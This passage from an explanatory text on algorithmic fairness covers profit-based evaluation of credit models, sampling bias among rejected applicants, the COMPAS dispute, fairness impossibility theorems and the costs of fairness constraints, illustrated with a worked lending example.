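They then tested the measure on loans that a government organisation made to small entrepreneurs between 1997 and 2007, 37,492 to new borrowers and 103,466 to returning ones. They chose a neural network's settings using accuracy, AUC or expected maximum profit, and set a cut-off to go with each of the three. Logistic regression had no settings to tune, so they only set its cut-offs. The table shows total profit in euros on loans kept out of training.

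| Model and borrowers | Accuracy | AUC | Expected maximum profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, new | 718,304 | 719,754 | 764,680 |
| Neural network, returning | 3,751,123 | 3,662,233 | 3,781,266 |
| Logistic regression, new | 691,468 | 691,468 | 691,485 |
| Logistic regression, returning | 3,648,778 | 3,528,172 | 3,687,437 |

Using the profit measure gave a higher profit in all four cases, but the gain ranged from 17 euros to about 6%. For new borrowers, AUC and expected maximum profit selected the same neural network settings, so the gain of nearly 45,000 euros came from the cut-off. The gains for both logistic regressions also came from the cut-off. In these three cases, a lender using AUC could have kept its model and changed only the cut-off.

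The gains also depend on good records of losses. When Verbraken and colleagues replaced the losses in their data with a standard theoretical distribution, profit fell by as much as 10% for returning borrowers, more than the measure had added.

In more recent work, the most profitable model also depends on how many borrowers the lender rejects. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) compares a model that uses written loan assessments with one that uses versions refined by ChatGPT. The model with refined text earned less when the lender rejected only the few riskiest borrowers, possibly because it underestimated their risk. It earned more after about 70 rejections, and its lead was largest at around 350 to 380. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) builds the business aim into the training of simple points-based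 scores. It uses data on 150,000 borrowers to illustrate the method, not to test its performance.

There is still a case for general measures such as AUC. *The shape of an ROC curve in the evaluation of credit scoring* points out that practitioners often use one credit score for several purposes. A model chosen for its profit at one cut-off may be a poor choice for the other purposes.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

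A real lender has to estimate profit from the people it accepted, and they can be very different from the people who apply.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusual data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants accepted in the usual way. When the researchers tested models only on applicants accepted in the usual way, their estimates of AUC were typically off by 0.12. Some lenders choose between models based on much smaller differences in AUC.

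Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to about 0.01 by including rejected applicants in the test. Their method uses the existing model's scores as rough probabilities to draw a possible outcome for each rejected applicant. It then calculates the performance measure for accepted and rejected applicants together, repeats this many times and averages the results. In simulations, even quite poor guesses worked better than leaving rejected applicants out.

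Guessing rejected applicants' outcomes to train a better model, which lenders call reject inference, helped less than better evaluation did. Counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter cut the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668. The researchers' own method, which adds only a selected set of rejected applicants, raised it to 0.817. Using loan terms typical of the US market, they estimated that better training could add up to 2.07 cents of profit per dollar lent, and better evaluation up to 5.67 cents when a lender used it to decide how many applicants to accept.

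These methods work poorly when the lender has never accepted anyone like the people it wants to assess. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. None of the 180,903 with credit scores below 660 led to a loan. Any estimate of how these applicants would have repaid has to rest on an assumption, because the lender's records contain no cases to check it against.

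Statisticians sometimes look for a "shadow variable", which helps predict the missing outcome but does not affect whose outcome is missing. For a lender, this would be something that predicts repayment but did not influence approval. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) tests how much such a variable can reveal. In simulations with 8,000 cases, the data could put a limit on the strength of the link between outcomes and missingness less than 7% of the time when the variable was only weakly related to the outcome, and 88.5% of the time when that relationship was much stronger.

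The direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random, as Monedo did. If the lender in the example approved a random 5% of the 1,100 people it refuses, it would expect to lose about 49 units, or 11% of its profit. Restricting the experiment to people with a score of 0.75 would cost only about 9 units, but the lender would learn nothing about those with a score of 0.4.

### Whose profit, and over what period

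The values of g and L usually describe a single loan, although a borrower who repays may borrow again. Suppose that everyone with a score of 0.75 who repays takes out a second loan, and that 90% of them repay it. The first loan loses 0.25 units on average. The second earns 0.5 on average, and three-quarters of the borrowers take it, so it adds 0.375 per applicant. Over both loans the lender gains 0.125 units per applicant, so it should approve the 700 people it would refuse if it counted only the first loan.

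Some lenders do consider long-term profit. *Mindsets and Management* (2025), an interview study of AI and women's access to finance, reports that two large financial technology companies include lifetime value in their credit assessments. Lifetime value is the expected revenue from a customer's interest, fees and future business, minus the cost of winning and serving that customer.

Including late fees can make risky borrowers profitable. Suppose the lender in the example collects 3.5 units in late fees from each borrower who eventually defaults. Its loss on a default drops from 4 to 0.5, and the cut-off drops to 0.33. Applicants with a score of 0.4 now bring in 0.1 units each on average, so the lender approves all 400 of them, and 240 default. According to the Philadelphia Fed, default can lead to aggressive debt collection, court action and more difficulty getting credit later. The lender's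 calculation leaves out these harms to the borrowers who default, who also pay the late fees.

A profit measure can also disadvantage people who pay on time. Lenders in the *Mindsets and Management* interviews associated larger loans and late payments more with men, so a model that predicts lifetime value might favour men even where women are no riskier. The interviews suggest how this could happen but do not measure how many women lose loans as a result.

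The philosopher Heather Champion observes in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* that the decision-maker typically chooses the costs and benefits of each kind of prediction and combines them in one performance measure. A lender could add the borrower's gains and losses to that measure, but it would have to decide how much weight to give them relative to its own.

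## Why fairness criteria conflict with one another

In the lending example, approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, which suggests equal treatment. But among applicants who would repay, the lender refuses a much larger share in group B than in group A. A news organisation and a software company argued over the same pattern in 2016. Researchers who followed the argument proved that no model could have satisfied both sides, except in two special cases.

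### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, scores defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors, which do not include race. To test it, the news organisation ProPublica obtained from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, the scores of everyone the office had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with criminal records (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

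| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS more often wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend and more often missed white defendants who did reoffend. ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants.

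Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) checked this with ProPublica's data in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended, and the rates were also close at the other nine scores. ProPublica answered that the scores might serve judges well but looked very different to defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals."

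Both sides had their facts right. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low and suggested seven, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found large gaps in the error rates at that cut-off too. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the positive predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

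Corbett-Davies and colleagues explained how both claims could be true. Black defendants in the data reoffended more often overall. If people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, a larger share of Black defendants must have high scores. Many people with high scores do not reoffend, so a larger share of the Black defendants who do not reoffend will also have high scores.

### How base rates tie the error rates together

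Chouldechova turned this explanation into an equation. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The rule selects Np × TPR people who have the outcome and N(1 − p) × FPR people who do not. Dividing the second number by the first gives the ratio of wrong selections to right ones, which is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives:

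FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the lending example, the right-hand side is 4.13 × 0.111 × 0.671 = 0.308 for group A and 2.23 × 0.111 × 0.391 = 0.097 for group B. These match the false positive rates of 30.8% and 9.7% at the cut-off of 0.8.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any decision rule, including a judge's intuition. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate, the only term that can differ is p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the rule makes no false positives.

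Suppose the lender tries to equalise the true positive rates by approving 350 of A's 600 top-scoring applicants at random and refusing the other 250. Of the 350, 315 repay, so the true positive rate in A falls to 39.1%, the same as in B. The positive predictive value is still 90% in both groups. But the false positive rate is now 17.9% in A and 9.7% in B, and the lender cannot equalise it without making the true positive rates or the positive predictive values unequal.

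COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times its rate for white defendants. By the same equation, this ratio is the product of 1.63 from the base rates, 0.85 from the positive predictive values and 1.38 from the true positive rates. If COMPAS had identified the same share of reoffenders in both groups, with the predictive values unchanged, the false positive rate would still have been 1.39 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

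### The impossibility theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves, so a different cut-off offers no escape. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class, which means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups
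- balance for the negative class, which means the same for people who do not have the outcome

All three conditions are appealing. Without calibration, a score of seven can mean different things for different races, and a judge who knows this has a reason to treat people with the same score differently. The balance conditions express the idea that people who go on to behave the same way should get similar scores.

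The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short enough to follow with the lender's numbers. Calibration means that 100 people with a score of 0.75 include 75 repayers, so their scores add up to the number of repayers among them. Adding up over all the scores, the total for group A must be 805 and the total for group B must be 690. Now let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in the two groups, and:

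195x + 805y = 805 (group A)

310x + 690y = 690 (group B)

The first equation gives x = 4.13(1 − y) and the second gives x = 2.23(1 − y). Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means prediction is perfect, with every repayer scoring 1 and every defaulter scoring 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions but do not guarantee it. The simplest score that meets them gives everyone the base rate, but that score is useless for deciding who should get a loan. A more informative score might still have unequal averages.

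Switching to demographic parity does not avoid the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) compares three families of criteria: equal score distributions across groups (demographic parity), equal score distributions across groups among people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three. The paper also notes that by the 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests had proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that these could not all hold at once.

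### An accounting identity for unfairness

An impossibility theorem rules out perfection but does not tell a lender how large the gaps have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation that does. It applies to scores with global calibration, which means that among all applicants with a given score, the share who repay equals the score. This is a weaker condition than calibration within groups, because a score can be too high for one group as long as it is too low for the other. For such scores:

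weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' repayment rates at the same score. Imbalance is the gap between their average scores among people with the same outcome. The last term is A's share of all repayers minus its share of all defaulters. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

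In the lending example, the mean squared error is 0.154. Group A makes up 53.8% of repayers and 38.6% of defaulters, a difference of 0.152, so the budget is 0.0235. The scores are exactly right for both groups, so miscalibration is zero and imbalance must account for the whole budget.

| | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in A | 0.833 | 0.688 |
| Average score in B | 0.748 | 0.561 |
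| Gap | 0.085 | 0.127 |
| Weight | 0.186 | 0.060 |
| Gap × weight | 0.0159 | 0.0076 |

The two products sum to 0.0235. Each weight is the share of applicants with that outcome, multiplied by A's share of those applicants and by B's share. A gap therefore counts more when the outcome is common and both groups are well represented among the applicants who have it. The miscalibration weights are calculated the same way, but with applicants grouped by score instead of outcome.

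The impossibility theorem follows because the right-hand side must be zero if miscalibration and imbalance are both zero. That requires either no error or equal base rates.

The equation also implies that making a model less accurate to make it fairer increases the budget, as long as the scores keep their global calibration. Suppose the lender gives all 2,000 applicants the same score, the overall base rate of 0.7475. The imbalance disappears, but applicants repay 80.5% of the time in A and 69% in B, so the lender now understates A's chances of repaying and overstates B's. The mean squared error rises to 0.189 and the budget to about 0.0288, all of it miscalibration.

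Better information has the opposite effect. Suppose new data let the lender split each group's applicants with a score of 0.75 into two halves, one that repays 95% of the time and one that repays 55%. The mean squared error falls to 0.140 and the budget to 0.0213, and the scores are still calibrated within both groups.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on the COMPAS data. As they gave their models more inputs, error and total measured unfairness both fell, much as the equation predicted. They then applied several standard methods for making models fairer. These tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase another, and the total usually rose. For example, penalising a model more heavily for imbalance among reoffenders reduced that imbalance but increased miscalibration.

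Elzayn and Goldin conclude from this that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements than as rivals. That is true of their total, but a decision-maker need not care about the total. Its weights come from the algebra, not from a judgment about which harms are worse, and gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A court that thinks false alarms are much worse than miscalibrated scores could reasonably accept a larger total in order to have fewer false alarms. Elzayn and Goldin call the equation descriptive rather than normative. It also leaves out approval rates, so two models with the same mean squared error can differ in how many loans they approve for each group.

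A lender that reduces scores to approvals and refusals also loses information. A version of the equation covers this case by treating the decision as a score with two values. At the cut-off of 0.8, approved applicants get 0.9 and refused applicants get 0.623, the share of them who would have repaid. The budget rises from 0.0235 to 0.0259. Unequal true and false positive rates account for 0.0179 of the new total. The other 0.0080 arises because 66.3% of A's refused applicants would have repaid, compared with 60% of B's. Two groups can therefore have equal positive predictive values even when their refused applicants would have repaid at different rates.

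Error and unfairness are less closely linked when the outcome is a quantity, such as the fraction of a loan that a borrower repays. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether it is above one half. The model predicts 0.25 for everyone below one half and 0.75 for everyone above it. One group makes up 10% of the people in the lower half and 90% of those in the upper half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. This model is calibrated within groups and has no imbalance, although it is far from perfect and the groups have very different average outcomes. The case is artificial, but it shows that part of the conflict comes from reducing an outcome to yes or no.

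### How close a model can come

Practitioners rarely insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show that many models can satisfy several seemingly incompatible criteria if the criteria need only hold within a small margin. They argue that meeting several criteria at once is much more achievable than researchers had believed.

This result is compatible with the approximate version of the theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. In that version, a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Both results can hold because much depends on how large a deviation still counts as "nearly".

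In the lending example, by the accounting identity, the budget of 0.0235 corresponds to a weighted average gap of 9.6 percentage points between the groups' scores. A regulator that tolerated gaps of up to 5 points would reject these scores. If B's base rate were 78% instead of 69%, and the mean squared error stayed the same, the average gap would be about 2.3 points and the lender might well pass. For a calibrated score, the gap is roughly the difference in base rates multiplied by the share of the variation in outcomes that the score does not explain. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding, which Elzayn and Goldin mention, that satisfying several criteria becomes easier as models improve.

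A lender that uses different rules for the two groups can come closer still. For example, it could keep the cut-off of 0.8 for group A. In group B, it could approve all 300 applicants with a score of 0.9, about 256 of the 400 with a score of 0.75, chosen at random, and two with a score of 0.4. The table compares this rule with the original one and with the rule that approves only 350 people in A. Each cell shows the figure for A, then B.

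| Rule | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.8 | 60% / 30% | 67.1% / 39.1% | 30.8% / 9.7% | 90% / 90% |
| 350 approved in A | 35% / 30% | 39.1% / 39.1% | 17.9% / 9.7% | 90% / 90% |
| 558 approved in B | 60% / 55.8% | 67.1% / 67.1% | 30.8% / 30.8% | 90% / 82.9% |

The last rule satisfies equalized odds almost exactly and comes close to demographic parity, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.93. The two groups' positive predictive values differ by about 7 points. However, the rule holds the groups to different standards, since an applicant with a score of 0.75 has a good chance of a loan in group B and no chance in group A. It also requires the lender to make loans that it expects to lose money on.

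Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this rule comes about as close as possible to meeting both criteria. Their bound applies to the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. For a yes-or-no decision, this sum must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Here the minimum is 0.115 × 0.363, or 4.2 points, which equals the remaining gap in approval rates. The original rule's sum is 58 points, so most of its disparity on these two criteria is not mathematically necessary.

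Matsui Smola and Smola also computed the best achievable rules for the COMPAS data and two sets of income data. When the aim was the largest difference between true and false positive rates, requiring exactly equal error rates did not reduce that difference in the group whose outcomes were harder to predict. Any reduction was in the group that was easier to predict. The same is true of the lending example. The difference in A is already as large as any cut-off allows, while the difference in B is only 0.363, when a cut-off of 0.7 would have given 0.407.

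### Why no checklist is enough

The main theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola is that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair, so an organisation cannot settle the matter by testing a model against every criterion on an agreed list.

In Matsui Smola and Smola's framework, a criterion compares two groups' averages of some quantity that depends on people's data. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one. Another criterion might compare the share of applicants who are self-employed and refused. The framework represents the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and the criterion holds if that distance is zero. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions. If the groups' data differ in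 any respect, the arrow has some length, and its direction gives a criterion that the model violates, even when base rates are equal.

The theorem sets a very demanding standard because any difference between the groups' data counts as a potential violation, and some violations would matter to nobody. If B's applicants are two years younger on average, that difference will violate some criterion, but it alone gives no one a complaint against the lender. The theorem is best read as a warning that passing a checklist doesn't prove a model is fair, not as evidence that every model is unfair.

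If the fairness criteria are chosen as well as possible, the largest violation that can remain shrinks as the list of criteria grows. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after two criteria. But these criteria were mathematical combinations chosen to capture as much variation in the data as possible, not the ones regulators use.

The theorem also connects to the older impossibility results. If a score is calibrated within groups and satisfies the best m criteria for equal error rates, its average distance from the true outcome is at most 1 divided by the product of √(m + 1) and the difference in base rates. The score therefore has to approach perfect prediction as m grows. This limit is loose in practice. The average distance for a calibrated score can never exceed 0.5, so with the lender's base-rate difference of 0.115, the limit rules nothing out until m reaches about 300.

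### Which criterion matters

Because the criteria conflict, someone has to decide which ones matter, and mathematics cannot settle that choice. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual criteria that fairness could require. Hedden imagines people who each hold a coin labeled with its probability of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the number is above one half, which seems perfectly fair to everyone. If the people are then divided between two rooms with different mixes of coins, the same algorithm's true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values can all differ between the rooms, and only calibration is sure to hold in both. Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require a criterion that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate.

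In the lending example, the scores are also true chances and the same cut-off applies to everyone. On Hedden's view, the gap in true positive rates does not show that the lender's model is unfair.

One reply is that rooms differ from races and sexes because nobody has suffered for being in the wrong room, whereas the difference between A and B may come from past discrimination, and refusing more of the applicants in B who would repay could prolong it. A defender of Hedden can accept this and say that the injustice lies in society, or in what the lender does with the predictions, rather than in the algorithm. The lender still has to decide what to do about the refusals.

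Calibration also gives weak protection on its own. Suppose the lender ignores the individual records of B's applicants and gives them all a score of 0.69. The score is calibrated, because 69% of them repay. At a cut-off of 0.8, the lender then refuses everyone in B, including 300 people with a 90% chance of repaying. An auditor who checked only calibration would still approve this lender. The example doesn't refute Hedden's argument, because Hedden claims only that fairness may require calibration, not that calibration guarantees fairness.

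The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that errors matter because fairness concerns how people are treated, while equal predictive accuracy concerns what a decision-maker should believe. Every decision rule strikes a balance between false positives and false negatives that reflects how bad each error is thought to be. A ratio between the two errors that differs by race suggests the rule may be giving different weight to the interests of different groups.

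ProPublica's table shows such a difference. Among Black defendants, COMPAS wrongly labelled 805 people high risk (false positives) and 532 low risk (false negatives), a ratio of about three to two. Among white defendants, it produced 349 false positives and 461 false negatives. A court that believes it is worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one might ask why false positives outnumbered false negatives only among Black defendants.

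The main objection is that these ratios differ whenever the distributions of risk differ, even if the decision-maker weighs errors identically for everyone. The lender refuses 4.4 repayers for every defaulter it funds in group A and 14 in group B, even though it applies the same cut-off to both. The ratios differ only because more of B's applicants score below the cut-off, which is the problem of inframarginality again.

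In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) treat a single cut-off as one important form of equality because it holds everyone to the same standard. They prove that the best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs different cut-offs for different races. Under such a rule, a court might detain white defendants with scores above 4 but Black defendants only with scores above 6. In Broward County, they found that such rules could also substantially reduce public safety.

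This objection refutes the claim that unequal error ratios prove unequal concern. The errors still matter, though, because the distribution of scores depends partly on what the decision-maker has bothered to find out. Suppose the lender obtained better records for group B alone, and these split B's 400 applicants with a score of 0.75 into 200 with a 95% chance of repaying and 200 with a 55% chance. At the same cut-off of 0.8, the lender would approve 500 people in B, and the true positive rate would rise from 39.1% to 66.7%, almost level with A's 67.1%. The original gap would then have reflected the lender's ignorance about B. A gap in error rates is therefore a good reason to investigate, even when the lender holds everyone to the same standard.

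Other moral starting points lead to other measures. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, matches several of them to the criteria:

- If designers are responsible only for what they intend, they should equalise the accuracy of their predictions, and unequal error rates are a foreseen side effect. Leben reads Northpointe's defence this way.
- If the aim is to avoid making people worse off, false positives matter most when a decision punishes. Leben objects that this would allow any amount of inequality in who is wrongly set free, and that freeing dangerous people harms the public.
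- If groups are entitled only to not having existing inequalities made worse, a gap in error rates is acceptable as long as it is no larger than the gap in base rates.
- If people should get what they deserve, qualified people in each group should have the same chance, which is equal opportunity.

The lender fails even the undemanding third test. Base rates differ by 11.5 points between groups, but the lender's true positive rates differ by 28 points and its false positive rates by 21. Someone can therefore criticize the lender without believing in strict equality between groups.

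The stakes also depend on what happens to the people selected. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants with high-risk labels a longer penalty than the rest. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the races is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. The COMPAS gap is 21.4 percentage points, so if the extra penalty were 100 days in jail, Black defendants who do not reoffend would spend about 21 more days there on average than their white counterparts, compared with about two more days if it were 10.

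The impossibility results limit the error rates but not the penalty for an error. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think a fair score must mean the same thing for every race, but they also think ProPublica's findings are a reason to look for other policies. They suggest that courts could end money bail and use electronic monitoring, so that a false positive would no longer mean going to jail.

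## What a fairness constraint costs

A lender has fewer ways than a court to reduce the harm of its mistakes, because a refused applicant goes without the loan. To make its error rates more equal, it has to change whom it approves, which usually costs money.

Researchers often treat fairness as a constraint in an optimisation problem. They look for the decision rule with the highest utility among those that meet a chosen fairness constraint. Utility may mean profit, public safety or some other aim. The utility lost to the constraint is the difference between that rule's utility and the utility of the best rule without the constraint.

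### Why fairness conditions lead to separate cut-offs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out the best rules. In their bail setting, detaining a defendant with a probability p of violent reoffending is worth p − c, where c is the number of violent crimes a detention must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. The lender's expected profit on a loan has the same form, 5(p − 0.8). With no fairness condition, the best rule selects everyone for whom this value is positive, so the cut-off is the same for all groups.

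If the lender must satisfy demographic parity, its most profitable choice at any approval rate is to approve the highest scorers in each group. At an approval rate of 60%, the cut-offs are 0.9 in group A and 0.75 in group B. A shared cut-off gives equal approval rates only if it approves everybody, which loses 525 units, or nobody.

The lender still has to choose the approval rate. Between 30% and 60%, each extra percentage point adds ten people from each group. The lender earns 5 units on the ten from A and loses 2.5 on the ten from B, so raising the rate adds 2.5 units of profit. The lender stops at 60% because the next applicants in both groups have a score of 0.75 and would lose it money. If the scores were spread smoothly, the two cut-offs would average 0.8, because the groups are the same size. The cut-off would then rise in A as well as fall in B.

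When false positive rates must be equal, the best rule also sets a cut-off score in each group. Suppose a rule approves 100 applicants in group B with a score of 0.75 and refuses 250 with a score of 0.9. Each set contains 25 people who would default. If the lender swaps the two sets, its false positive rate stays the same, but it lends to 225 repayers instead of 75. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that an improving swap exists whenever a rule passes over higher scores for lower ones within a group. The cut-offs will generally differ between groups, because the groups have different shares of defaulters above any given score.

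The same reasoning holds if the false positive rates only have to be within some margin of each other. It also holds when base rates are equal. If two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at the extremes, a shared cut-off will still select different shares of each. A fairness condition can therefore reduce profit or accuracy even where the impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

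### The cost in the lending example

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender must approve 67.1% of the applicants in B who would repay, the same share as in A. That is 463 people, 193 more than it already approves. To reach them, it must make about 257 more loans to applicants with a score of 0.75, of whom 64 default. The table gives the most profitable rule under each condition.

| Condition | Extra loans in B | Profit | Share of maximum |
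|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 450 | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | 257 | 386 | 86% |
| Equal false positive rates | 262 | 385 | 85% |
| Equalized odds | 258 | 381 | 85% |
| Demographic parity | 300 | 375 | 83% |

The equal opportunity constraint costs the lender 64 units, or a third of a unit for each additional repayer in B who gets a loan. The lender could also equalise the true positive rates by refusing 250 of A's best applicants, but that would cost 125 units and help nobody in B.

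Equal opportunity raises accuracy from 61.25% to 67.7%, because three-quarters of the 257 new borrowers repay, but it lowers the lender's profit by 14%. A study that reported only accuracy would therefore show an improvement but not the lost profit.

### Credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of several fairness conditions using data on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. A score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, corresponded to an 82% chance of avoiding default. They therefore imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of repaying, which means it loses about 4.6 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

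| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate break-even score for each racial group | 100% |
| One shared score | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The most profitable rule here has a different credit-score cut-off for each racial group, because the same score corresponded to different repayment rates in different groups. This is consistent with the result about a single cut-off, which concerns the true probability of repayment. A single cut-off of 82% on that probability becomes several cut-offs on the score. Using one score cut-off for every group cost the lender only 0.7% of its profit.

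Equalized odds cost almost three times as much as equal opportunity here because the scores predicted default less well for minority groups than for white borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use its better information about white applicants to avoid defaulters. Equalized odds rules this out, because the lender would then turn away a larger share of white defaulters than of other defaulters. The lender has to treat every group as if its defaults were as hard to predict as those of the hardest group, partly by approving some applicants at random. Equalized odds also made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan. In the lending example, the two constraints cost nearly the same because the scores separate repayers from defaulters about equally well in both groups at the relevant point.

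The ranking of the conditions is more informative than the exact percentages, because no real lender faced these numbers. The chance of defaulting on a new loan at a score of 620 was only about 2%, compared with 18% for any account. Hardt and colleagues used the higher figure because it made the differences between the criteria easier to see.

They also argue that making the lender bear the cost is useful. Without a fairness constraint, a lender may not bother to learn how to assess a small group, and qualified people in that group go without loans. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions cost the lender money, which gives it a reason to improve them. By contrast, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes an economic model by Fu and colleagues in which requiring parity leaves everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms invest less in accuracy.

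The lending example suggests how both could be right. Suppose the lender can buy the better data described earlier, which split applicants with a score of 0.75 into halves that repay 95% and 55% of the time. Such data about B would be worth 150 units to the lender without a constraint and 212 under equal opportunity. Data about A would be worth 112.5 units without the constraint and only 67 with it, because each extra repayer the lender finds in A obliges it to approve more people in B. The lender therefore has more reason to research the group that is behind and less reason to research the group that is ahead. The overall effect depends on which kind of research the lender would otherwise have done.

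### Defendants in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured how much fairness constraints reduced public safety, using ProPublica's data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They trained a model without race as an input to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. Each detention rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. For each fairness condition, the team found the risk cut-offs that prevented the most violent crime. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, setting the cut-offs on 70% of the cases and measuring the results on the rest.

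| Condition | Estimated rise in violent crime | Detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The rise is relative to the violent crime that released defendants would commit under the safest rule. "Low risk" means that the safest rule would have released the person. Since the number of detainees is fixed, a constraint meant to reduce unfair detention puts some low-risk people in jail, each in place of a higher-risk person who goes free.

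The safest rule also has a drawback, which falls mostly on Black defendants. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not later arrested for a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%.

Both sets of figures depend on choices the researchers made. The third condition has the smallest effect partly because they treated prior convictions as a legitimate reason for different detention rates. If they had counted every input as legitimate, the condition would have ruled nothing out and had no effect. They also fixed the detention rate at 30%, which excludes responses such as detaining fewer people from every group. That would reduce wrongful detention for everyone but allow more crime.

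More recent measurements vary even more widely. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted the decisions of several models on eight datasets. On the FairGround dataset, the adjustments removed 96% to 97% of the gap in selection rates for each of three models, but lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points for one, 14.8 for another and only 1.0 for the third. On COMPAS data and US census data, the losses were 3.5 points or less. On a dataset about students, one model lost 7.6 points of accuracy and the gap grew. These figures partly reflect a change in what the models were optimising, so they don't isolate the effect of the fairness constraint. Even so, a percentage from one model or dataset is a poor guide to how much accuracy another organisation would lose.

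### The Pareto frontier

A lender can choose to close part of the gap in approval rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of rules that cannot be improved on one aim without losing on another, and it shows how much profit the lender gives up for each reduction in the gap. In the lending example, every ten extra loans to B's applicants with a score of 0.75 narrow the gap by one percentage point and cost 2.5 units of profit. The frontier is therefore a straight line from a gap of 30 points and a profit of 450 to no gap and a profit of 375.

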